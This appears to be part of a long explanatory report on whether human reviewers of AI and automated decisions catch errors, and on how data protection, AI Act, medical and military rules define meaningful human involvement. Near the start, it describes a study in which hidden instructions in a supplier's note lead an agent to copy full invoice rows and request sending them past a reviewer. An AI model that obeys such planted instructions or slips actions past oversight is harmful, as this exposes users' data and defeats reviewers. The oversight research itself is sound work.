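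Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether a better screen would help. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file has an ordinary name, so the request looks harmless to anyone who sees only the last step.

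The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four screens. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
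| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

More information helped a good deal. The summary, which in this example would show that the file came from the raw invoice rows, seems to have helped slightly more than the log, but after adjustment the difference was uncertain and could have been zero. The summary gave no advantage in cases that depended on a link across several steps, where volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen. The volunteers were unpaid and recruited through social media, and the researchers describe their analysis as exploratory because they had not registered it in advance.

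Decisions also took about twice as long with the best screen as with the worst, so the imaginary bank with 80,000 actions a day would need about twice as many reviewers. False alarms would be a bigger problem. If 1% of the actions were unsafe, moving from the worst screen to the best would stop nearly 250 more of them each day, but reviewers would also refuse about 4,600 more legitimate ones. Real reviewers would probably refuse fewer legitimate actions and catch fewer unsafe ones, because the volunteers came to expect half of all requests to be unsafe and real reviewers would not.

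Some defects never appear on an approval screen. After their interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with a coding agent while recording their gaze, heart signals and actions. The agent sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed, and sometimes code with a silent defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, either because they ran only generic checks or because they misread the evidence of a fault. Supervisors' confidence in their own attention is therefore a poor measure of how attentive they are.

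Reports of damage from actual use show a similar mix of causes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyzes 290 reports of agents harming people's files and attributes 105 partly to problems with user review. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt gave the user too little information, for instance by showing a script's name but not what the script would do. Nobody files a report when a prompt prevents the damage, so these numbers can't show how often approval works.

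### When reviewers do stop harm

Reviewers sometimes catch errors. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* mentions child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's mistaken advice, and people who took over from autonomous cars that were getting into danger. These examples are fairly credible because the article is otherwise pessimistic. Both kinds of reviewer have evidence that doesn't come from the machine they are checking. A child welfare worker may know things about a family that aren't in the algorithm's data, and a driver can see the road.

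*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) describes people supervising agents on web pages with "dark patterns", designs that manipulate users into choices such as accepting hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised an agent. This was largely because they were cautious and often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. But they also focused on the agent's chosen path, noticed less of the rest of the page, and missed some actions because the screen changed too fast.

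Experienced users may also be moving from approving each action to supervising the agent, rather than giving up on both. Another Anthropic study found that new users of Claude Code automatically approve every action in about 20% of their sessions and that experienced users do so more often, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, although The Decoder describes the increase as slight. An interruption shows that somebody was watching, at least at that moment, but not how many errors they had missed before it.

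### Designs that give the reviewer a better chance

Giving reviewers independent information is among the best-supported ways to help them catch errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians with AI training each assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. The advice for three cases contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the chatbot's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three models from different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9), but the trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. Doctors may also come to trust a green light as uncritically as they trusted the diagnosis, and different models can make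 the same mistake.

Explanations from the system are less dependable, because they come from the same source the reviewer is supposed to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, concludes that they don't consistently reduce automation bias and can occasionally increase trust in a wrong recommendation. It also notes that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. A useful explanation would therefore make checking easier, for example by linking to the line in the customer's file that the decision is based on.

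Another approach asks the reviewer to record her own judgement before she sees the machine's. If a doctor has already written down "pneumonia" and the AI's answer differs, she must notice the difference and decide which to believe. But she does the whole job herself, which removes much of the saving. A bank could reserve this approach for difficult loans, or for a random sample of ordinary ones, but using it for 80,000 small actions a day would make no sense.

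An employer can also plant test errors, as the researchers did in most of these experiments. If a bank added 50 false refund claims to a month's work and the clerks stopped 20, it would know they were catching about 40% of errors of that kind. Planting errors also makes errors less rare, which ought to help clerks stay vigilant, although the experiments used them only to measure attention. The bank would have to ensure that approving a false claim never paid out real money, and vary the claims so that clerks didn't learn to recognise the tests.

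Asking less often is perhaps the simplest change. Drawing on practitioners' experience, *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone, with stronger warnings for those that can't. Cost gives firms another reason to choose carefully what people review. In an opinion article in The Business Times, *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of one banking customer-service agent. His company sells to firms that build such systems, but he makes a sensible proposal to put people where they change the outcome and check whether they do.

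### Why the override rate can't settle the matter

Companies often judge review by how frequently people reject or change the system's output, because that number is easy to collect. It is also easy to misread. Imagine three banks whose agents each make 10,000 decisions, and whose reviewers each overturn 100 of them:

| | Wrong decisions by the agent | Wrong decisions stopped | Right decisions overturned | Errors that get through |
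|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bank A | 100 | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| Bank B | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 900 |
| Bank C | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Banks A, B and C all have an override rate of 1%. Bank A has a good agent and alert reviewers. Bank B has a poor agent, and its reviewers miss nine errors in ten. Bank C's reviewers make things worse because every decision they overturn was right.

The 97% approval rate for Claude Code's prompts has the same ambiguity. Anthropic says most of the commands are probably safe and routine, in which case a careful user would approve nearly all of them. The planted commands are much better evidence of inattention because the right answer was known. A high override rate is no more conclusive than a low one. In the hiring and lending experiment, professionals often rejected the AI's advice, but doing so did not improve their decisions.

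A low rate also does not mean that a checkpoint is pointless. Pan notes that a bank may still need one for audit or accountability, provided it can explain which risk the checkpoint controls. A reviewer who stops one transfer a year may be worth her salary if that transfer would have emptied a pension fund.

To learn whether review works, a company needs to know which decisions were wrong. It can plant errors, or have someone independently re-examine a random sample of the cases that reviewers approved. For medicine, *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first judgement, the AI's result and the final decision, then counting changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong. If the AI led a doctor to correct eight wrong diagnoses and abandon six right ones, she would make two more correct diagnoses overall, but six patients would be misdiagnosed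 because of the AI.

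## When do data protection and AI laws count human involvement as meaningful?

Under the main laws on automated decisions, meaningful human involvement depends mostly on whether the reviewer understands the system's output, has the power to change the result, and sees the case before the decision takes effect. She doesn't have to catch any particular share of errors. Under data protection law, her involvement can exempt a decision from the special rules on automation. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires companies to make oversight possible even for systems whose output a person always approves.

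Suppose a bank's software approves good loan applications by itself and sends the others to a clerk with a recommendation to refuse. These applicants hear nothing until she has clicked. She confirms 200 refusals a day and overturns one or two, which gives her about two minutes per case over seven productive hours. Her screen shows a credit score and the main reason for it, and she can open the full application.

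If no refusal can take effect without a reviewer's approval, she is a human in the loop in the plainest sense. Whether her involvement counts as meaningful depends on which law applies, and often on whether she opens the application.

### Europe's rule on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people from decisions that a company makes by automated means alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as refusing a loan. The law firm Mills & Reeve explains in *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) that a company can make such decisions only if it relies on a contract, a legal obligation or the person's consent. Even then, it must protect the people affected, usually by letting them contest the result with a human.

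Regulators have long rejected the idea that the bank could pay somebody to click "confirm" and then claim its decision was not "solely" automated. In joint guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities required a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. The Dutch authority's 2025 guidance also requires more than a token gesture, according to Sourcepoint, a company that sells privacy software.

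While the UK still applied the EU's rule, its Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) explained how to recognise token review. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), the ICO warned that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output. It also wanted reviewers to feel confident that their employer wouldn't penalise them for overriding the system.

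The clerk's high rate of agreement doesn't by itself prove that she is careless, but the bank needs some evidence that she did more than agree, such as a short note of what she checked. If each note takes her 30 seconds, she loses a quarter of her checking time.

The leading case on Article 22, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, went further and looked at what happens before a file reaches the clerk. A lender had turned OQ down after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, and OQ wanted to know how the agency had calculated it. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms. Before the Court of Justice of the European Union, it argued that the lender, not the agency, had made the decision.

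As Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it is solely automated, and its effects are serious enough. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically or that refusing credit is serious, but it was less clear that a score is a decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". Relying on this finding, the Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when choosing whether to lend.

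The Court wanted to close a gap. If only the lender's refusal had counted as a decision, OQ could have demanded an explanation only from the lender, which hadn't calculated the score and couldn't explain it. SCHUFA could have explained the score, but the rules on automated decisions would not have required it to.

Under the judgment, an outside agency may have made the legally important decision before the bank's clerk sees the application. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* stresses that this can be true even if bank staff take part, as long as they follow the score in almost every case. The Court gave no percentage for how often a customer must follow the score to draw "strongly" on it, so an agency can't easily tell which of its customers bring it within the rule.

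This test is awkward because a careful clerk will also follow a reliable score almost every time. The Court did not have to decide whether careful review would change its answer, because its decision depended on the score and how far lenders relied on it.

The bank also has to comply with Article 22 even if no applicant invokes it. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the Court read the article as a prohibition in principle.

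In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €825 million, almost 2% of its worldwide turnover for 2025, for breaking the rule with software that suspended drivers for low ratings or suspected fraud. Mills & Reeve report that Uber has appealed. Uber's case is easier than the clerk's because no human assessed the drivers' accounts at all. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* addresses a situation closer to hers, advising companies that routine approval of a system's recommendation is unlikely to be enough.

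### The UK's newer test

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". This writes into law how regulators had already interpreted the word "solely".

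The larger change is in how UK law treats automated decisions. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* quotes the ICO's description of a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards". A British bank can now refuse loans automatically if it informs applicants, gives them access to a human, and lets them make representations and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive information such as health data, and the bank would face these limits if its software relied on evidence of an applicant's illness.

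The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, as a credit score does. The Act also lets the government make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that declare particular arrangements meaningful or not, so the legal status of the clerk's involvement could change even if her job doesn't.

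Most of the detail comes from the ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The ICO wants a reviewer to assess the decision while she can still affect it, and to have the discretion and authority to change it. She should have enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks, and should consider the data and factors behind the decision. The organisation should record her involvement.

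Several kinds of human work don't count as meaningful involvement. The engineer who designed a bank's scoring system isn't meaningfully involved in a refusal, because he did his work long before the customer applied. An employee who only types the application into the system isn't either. A review that happens only after a customer complains is too late to make the original decision a human one, although the bank may still have to offer it as a safeguard.

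In the ICO's example of involvement that does count, an employer's clocking-in system flags a worker who has often been late, and a human resources manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. This resembles the clerk's job, except that the manager can easily check the recorded times for lateness, whereas the clerk can't tell from a score of 540 whether the applicant will repay.

The clerk probably meets the requirements on timing and authority. But the ICO wants her to apply all the criteria every time, and considers occasional spot checks insufficient because the unchecked decisions have no meaningful human involvement. If she gives 190 plain refusals 40 seconds each and spends the rest of her day on ten borderline applications, she has almost half an hour for each of the ten. This may well be the best way to find wrongful refusals, but the other 190 decisions could still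 count as solely automated in law.

A British bank may therefore prefer to stop asking her to confirm every decision. It could refuse all 200 applicants automatically, provide the safeguards, and have her handle only the cases that people contest. If 10% of applicants contested, she would have 21 minutes for each of the 20 cases. Those applicants could also send her payslips or correct a wrong address, which would give her information the software lacked. The 10% is invented, though, and people who don't suspect an error will rarely contest it. The arrangement is better for applicants who complain, but the others lose the chance that an alert clerk would catch an error they hadn't noticed.

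*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for LOTI, an organisation that works with London's councils on technology, separates two easily confused roles of human review. Review can determine whether a decision is solely automated, and it can also be something the law requires after a decision has been made. The clerk who confirms refusals has the first role. If the refusals are openly automated and she handles the contested cases, she has the second.

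The same Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are entirely automated only if nobody had a chance to approve, refuse or affect them. The clerk would easily pass this test because she has that chance 200 times a day, whether or not she uses it. For the police, the Act requires meaningful human involvement but allows it to come later in some cases. For example, if telling a suspect about a decision would harm an investigation, the police can withhold the usual safeguards as long as they reconsider the decision with that involvement as soon as reasonably practicable.

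The ICO has not yet settled its criteria. It consulted on them from 31 March to 29 May 2026, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that the ICO planned to publish final guidance that summer. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected to take effect until 2027. There is some reason to want the detail soon, as the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that, in recruitment, the ICO found employers needed more safeguards than they seemed to have.

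### What the AI Act requires instead

Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, a human decision at the end doesn't take a system outside the rules. The Act classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including assessing people's creditworthiness. According to National Law Review, employment systems may also be high-risk even where a person formally makes the final decision. Even if the bank replaced its clerk with a committee of experienced lenders who read every application, its scoring software would still need to meet the Act's requirements.

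Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The measures should suit the system's risks, its degree of autonomy and the setting in which people use it.

The person overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, monitor it, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. She must also be able to decide not to use the system in a particular case, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. For the clerk's software, the provider might supply training on typical scoring errors, a screen that shows which facts lowered the score, an override button and a control that suspends the whole system.

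These are mostly abilities, and a provider could give a bank clerk all of them without her ever using any. The word "effectively" should mean that a hard-to-find override button doesn't satisfy the article, but the provider doesn't control how many cases the bank gives her each day.

Article 26 deals with part of that problem by placing duties on the deployer. The bank must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. It must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system operates. A clerk with two minutes per case and a manager who complains whenever she overturns a refusal arguably lacks the necessary support, even if the software is excellent. But the article sets no minimum time per case, so the bank could dispute this.

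Neither Article 14 of the AI Act nor Article 22 of the GDPR generally requires a person to approve each output. The AI Act does require this for some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. For lending, a human on the loop could satisfy Article 14 if she had suitable information and could step in. But the refusals she didn't review would still count as solely automated under Article 22, so a bank in France or Germany has to consider both laws.

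The high-risk requirements don't apply yet. EU lawmakers have postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as lending and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Technical standards should eventually give providers more detail on how to comply, and the Act requires the European Commission to write guidelines on applying the requirements.

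Some businesses still feel they have too little guidance. In the November opinion article *AI’s human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) complains that the rules require a competent, trained person with authority, but that nobody explains exactly how to provide one or who it should be. Her complaint is somewhat unfair, because Article 14 is fairly specific about what the person must be able to do. But she is right about the question that matters most to the clerk's employer, because the Act doesn't specify how many files one person can competently oversee in a day.

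### California's three conditions

Rules from California's privacy regulator cover automated decision-making technology, which means technology that processes personal information and replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. A business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement (Faegre Drinker, 2025).

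For the involvement to count, the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other information relevant to the decision, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. If any of these conditions is not met, the technology has substantially replaced the reviewer.

The clerk is likely to fail the middle condition. Reading a score and confirming the refusal is hardly analysis, and the applicant's income and debts are plainly relevant. If she opens the application and considers whether the score makes sense, she may pass in two minutes, because the definition sets no minimum time. The definition also has no equivalent of the ICO's warning about profiling or its request for a record of each review, though a bank that kept no records would struggle to prove what she did.

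The regulator chose this wording after criticism of a broader draft. Faegre Drinker report that the May 2025 revisions narrowed the definition. Some respondents still found it too broad, but the California Privacy Protection Agency disagreed in *FSOR Appendix B*, its replies to comments. The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, under the California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025). Businesses that use the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the duties on automated decisions, according to Mayer Brown (2026).

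If the clerk fails the test, the bank must tell applicants about the technology before using it, explain its use on request and generally let them opt out. Mondaq's *California Finalizes New CCPA Rules on ADMT, Cybersecurity Audits and Risk Assessments* notes an exception to the opt-out for businesses that offer an appeal to a human. If she passes, Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* describes such decisions as excluded from the definition, so the bank has none of these duties.

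California's rules on human involvement may not apply to some bank lending decisions. The regulations list lending as a significant decision, but the state privacy law behind them exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal law on financial privacy. Wyrick Robbins' *New CCPA Risk Assessment and Automated Decision-Making Technology Regulations* concludes that the rules therefore don't apply to lending decisions that use such information. Capco's *California's new automated decisionmaking technology rules*, from a consultancy that advises banks, argues instead that banks can't rely on the exemption because the regulations explicitly mention financial decisions.

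The law firm's reading seems stronger, because a regulation normally can't remove an exemption granted by the statute it implements. The regulation's mention of lending still has a purpose, since some lenders use information that the federal law doesn't cover. Capco is more persuasive about mixed data, because if the bank's software combined a loan application with browsing history bought from an advertiser, part of the information might fall outside the exemption.

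### One clerk, four answers

Suppose the clerk has proper training and real authority. On a good day she opens each application and considers whether the score makes sense. On a bad day she reads the score and clicks. The likely results are as follows, leaving aside California's exemption for financial data:

| Law | If she opens and considers each application | If she only reads the score and clicks |
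|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The bank's refusals are probably outside the rule, though an outside agency's score may still be inside it | The bank needs a contract, a legal basis or consent, and must offer safeguards |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Probably outside the rules on automated decisions | The bank may continue, but must offer safeguards |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The duties on provider and bank apply | The same duties apply, and the bank may be failing in its own |
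| California | Outside the rules | Notice, explanation, and an opt-out or human appeal |

In the two data protection regimes and in California, if the clerk's involvement meets the legal test, the applicant loses protections that a fully automated refusal would have given him. This makes sense if her review is worth at least as much to him as those protections. The evidence on human reviewers gives reason to doubt that it always is, particularly when the clerk is near the end of her 200 files and has seen very few obvious mistakes.

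This legal test also gives businesses a reason to spend as little as they can on human review that still counts as meaningful. Under these rules, a bank gains nothing by giving a clerk ten minutes to review a decision if two are enough, but removing the clerk would bring new duties. The incentive is weaker in the UK than it was, because a bank that admits to automating its refusals no longer has to fit within a narrow list of exceptions.

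Better human oversight helps the bank comply with the AI Act but doesn't exempt it. However, Article 14 doesn't by itself give the applicant a person who will reconsider his case. He has to look elsewhere for that, including to data protection law, which may not apply if the clerk reviewed his case well enough. The two kinds of rule therefore work better together than alone, although a company may find it burdensome to comply with both.

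### When no single action looks like the decision

These laws are harder to apply if the bank replaces its scoring software with an agent that handles whole applications. Suppose the agent asks an applicant for three months of payslips, labels her freelance income "irregular", requests a tax return within 48 hours, moves her to a slower queue, and closes the file when she doesn't reply. She doesn't get a loan, even though the agent never refused her one. The agent takes hundreds of small actions like these every day.

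The law firm Stevens & Bolton notes that neither the UK's 2025 Act nor the AI Act expressly addresses agentic AI. The ICO's draft definition of a "decision" includes any conclusion that follows from analysis and may influence later actions, so it could cover much of what the agent does. Labelling the income "irregular" would probably qualify. Applying a simple rule that a person set in advance would not count as a decision, as when a shop's system rejects a type of payment card that the owner has chosen not to accept. A 48-hour deadline is therefore the bank's own decision if the bank gives it to every applicant, but the agent's if the agent chooses it for this applicant because of her profile.

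The decision must also be significant, which can depend on the person affected. A request for a tax return seems minor, but a deadline that is trivial for most people could end the application of someone who is in hospital that week. For decisions made at scale, the ICO advises organisations to apply the safeguards to everyone if they can't confidently tell whom their decisions affect seriously. For an agent that takes hundreds of small actions, following this advice strictly could mean sending a great many notices about very minor matters.

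The SCHUFA judgment suggests another way to find the important step. If applications labelled "irregular" almost always end in closure, the label works much like a poor credit score, and one could argue that the agent made the real decision when it attached the label. That argument would extend a ruling about one clearly defined score to an entry in an agent's log. The bank would also need to know which of the agent's conclusions determine the outcome, and it may not have analysed that.

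Putting the clerk at the end of this process would help less than it seems. Reviewing the closure would only confirm that the applicant missed a deadline. To take account of the factors behind the decision, as the ICO wants, she would have to go back to the label and check whether freelance income justified it. She would have a similar task in California if closing the file amounts to denying a loan, which seems a reasonable reading. The earlier steps, taken separately, probably don't provide or deny anything.

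Article 14 is easier to apply to such an agent because it doesn't depend on identifying a decision. The overseer must be able to monitor how the system operates and stop it, however many actions it has taken. She might notice that files from freelance workers close twice as often as others, which reviewing a single file wouldn't reveal. But the requirement applies only if the agent is high-risk, and a bank might argue that an agent that only collects documents is doing preparatory work. That argument should fail if the agent profiles applicants, because the Act's exemption for preparatory tasks doesn't cover profiling.

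The ICO has started to address AI agents more directly. Its *Data protection and privacy risks* acknowledges that organisations may build automated decisions into agentic systems, in which case the existing rules apply if the effects are serious. In May 2026 the ICO promised dedicated guidance on agentic AI, and on 8 October it opened a call for evidence. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the regulator expects an agent's level of autonomy to be a "deliberate" choice, with permissions and approval thresholds proportionate to the risk. It also cites human approval for high-risk actions as one emerging approach.

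This approach focuses on choosing in advance which actions need a person, rather than on classifying each decision. It would suit the lending agent fairly well, since the bank could require human approval before any file closes. But the bank would have to recognise that setting a 48-hour deadline can be a high-risk action, even though an ordinary list of the agent's permissions would probably include it under "send email".

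## How do medicine, weapons and road transport define the human's role?

Laws that cover every industry have to describe the human reviewer in general terms, but rules for a single industry can be more specific, and they give the human different jobs. In American medicine, the human is a professional who can check the reasoning behind a recommendation. In the Pentagon's weapons policy, the human is a commander or operator who exercises judgement over the use of force but does not have to approve each target. In Britain's law on self-driving vehicles, the human sits in the driving seat and may not be watching the road.

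### A doctor who can check the reasoning

Suppose a hospital patient has a chest infection and software suggests an antibiotic. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical software as a device, which can mean that a manufacturer needs clearance or approval before selling it. In 2016 Congress took some software for clinicians out of the definition of a device. Two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, set out the four criteria that such software has to meet:

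1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It gives a health care professional recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets her independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

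The fourth criterion in effect defines meaningful human involvement. In guidance reissued on 29 January, the FDA (2026) recommends that the software or its labelling explain in plain language what information the software needs, how its developers built and tested it, and what data they relied on. The software should also show what is unknown about the patient. In the chest infection case, the doctor might see that the software took account of an antibiotic the patient had last spring but found no record of allergies. She would then have a reason to ask him about allergies before prescribing.

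This criterion concerns what the software is meant to let doctors do, regardless of how a particular doctor uses it. If she prescribes each suggestion without reading the explanation, the software still doesn't count as a device. Under UK data protection law, by contrast, if a bank clerk had the same habit, his refusals could count as solely automated decisions. The stakes of the FDA's test are also higher, because the doctor's ability to check the software replaces the regulator's own check. This asks a lot of doctors, since even those with AI training did worse with faulty advice than with sound advice in the Pakistani trial.

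The FDA partly accepts this point. It warns in its guidance that automation bias increases in urgent situations, because the professional has no time to consider other information. It therefore doesn't think software for "a critical, time-sensitive task" can meet the fourth criterion. Software that warned that a patient's infection was turning into sepsis, a life-threatening reaction, would be a device however well it explained the warning. Similarly, the FDA would not regulate a tool that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking history and a few other facts, but it would regulate one that predicts heart trouble in the next 24 hours.

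The January 2026 guidance replaced a 2022 version in which the FDA treated urgency as part of the third criterion. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the agency's overall approach to urgent decisions is unchanged, and that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical. "Time-critical" could cover many health care settings, according to National Law Review. A manufacturer may therefore struggle to predict whether a doctor's review will keep its product outside the device rules.

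The FDA also revised how it treats software that gives a single answer. It ordinarily reads the third criterion as requiring options, because it thinks one specific instruction directs the doctor's judgement instead of supporting it. It now says it won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotic use.

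In the experiment on diagnostic explanations, physicians followed the model's wrong first choice far more often when it listed several diagnoses than when it gave its standard output. The preference for options makes sense in principle, since a doctor with a list has to choose from it. But this result, though not enough on its own to overturn a policy, is a reason to doubt that a list keeps the doctor thinking for herself.

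Some software is a device whether or not a person can review its output. A program that looks for tumours in a mammogram is a device even if the radiologist can see the same image and check every mark on it. Software that makes recommendations to patients is also a device, even if the patient can check the advice.

### A refusal that only a licensed professional can make

California has a blunter rule for health insurers, which often decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before they pay for it. Some use AI to help. A state law, SB 1120, has governed this since January 2025. Yoo and Harned's *California’s SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review* explains that the law appears to apply to reviews before, during and after treatment. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity.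 Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may do so.

If the hospital asks an insurer to pay for ten more days of treatment, software can collect the records and compare them with clinical guidelines. But before the insurer refuses, a suitable professional must consider the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's medical history and his individual circumstances. The written refusal to the doctor must also include the professional's name and direct telephone number. This gives the professional a good reason to read the file, because the doctor may call to challenge the decision.

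Once the insurer has the information it needs, the law also normally requires it to decide within five working days, or within 72 hours if the patient faces an imminent and serious threat to his health. But the law sets no minimum time for a review, so a licensed physician could confirm 200 refusals a day, like the bank's clerk, although she would find it harder to claim that she had considered each patient's circumstances.

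The word "delay" may prove useful as insurers adopt agents. If an insurer's agent kept asking for documents at short notice, as the lending agent did, it would at least arguably be delaying care, so the insurer couldn't defend it by pointing out that the agent never refused care.

It is less clear whether software may approve treatment by itself. The ban mentions only denying, delaying and modifying, which suggests that software may approve, but another sentence reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for a licensed professional. The reading that allows software to approve treatment seems more sensible, because the patient needs little protection from an insurer that agrees to pay.

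An insurer that breaks these rules faces administrative penalties. According to the California Legislature (2025), a wilful violation by a health plan is a crime.

### Judgement over the use of force

The US Department of Defense issued its policy on autonomous weapons in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The revised policy, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does not require a person to approve every strike.

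The Pentagon's directive distinguishes weapons by who selects the target, according to the definitions quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). A semi-autonomous weapon, such as a missile that homes in on an aircraft the operator chose, attacks only targets that an operator has selected, so the operator is in the loop for target selection. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself, but the operator can override it and is therefore only on the loop.

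Suppose forty drones are flying at a warship. The crew switches on a gun that decides which drone to shoot first, and an operator stands ready to stop it. Because the gun defends a crewed ship and fires only at objects, it can go through the military's ordinary approval process. If it were also designed to target people on the shore, three senior officials would have to approve it before formal development, and a similar group of three would have to approve it before the navy put it into service.

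The operator must be able to tell which actions are hers and which the weapon will take, what state the system is in, and how to switch its functions on and off. She doesn't need to know why it shot one drone before another. The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or request further input from the operator. Much of the human judgement therefore comes before the weapon fires, when a commander decides where to use it and for how long.

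People who authorise, direct or operate such weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war. The department's ethical principles also hold its personnel responsible for the AI they develop, deploy and use. These duties cover everyone involved, but it could be hard to identify who was at fault if a commander relied on an engineer's test results and the engineer had not foreseen the conditions in which the commander would use the weapon.

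The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has attracted much criticism because it doesn't specify how much judgement is required. The Arms Control Association points out that the 2023 directive again left it unexplained, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clarify areas of ambiguity. Some vagueness is defensible, because a level of judgement that is appropriate for shooting down drones at sea would be reckless for bombing a town, and a single definition might fit neither. But a commander can hardly violate a requirement that sets no clear minimum. The directive's duties on testing, controls and senior approval probably constrain commanders more than the phrase does.

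American policy may also be moving away from human approval. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a June 2026 Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes an unpublished revision of US targeting doctrine that the military approved in April. The revised doctrine calls current systems "human in the loop" because "a human initiates actions", and describes future systems in which AI initiates them while people monitor. Here the phrase refers to starting an action, although elsewhere it usually means approving one that the machine has proposed.

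A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". This is compatible with the military doctrine that plans for AI to act first, since the doctrine is partly about the future and the official didn't define a critical decision. But someone who read only the official's statement would not guess that the military was making such plans.

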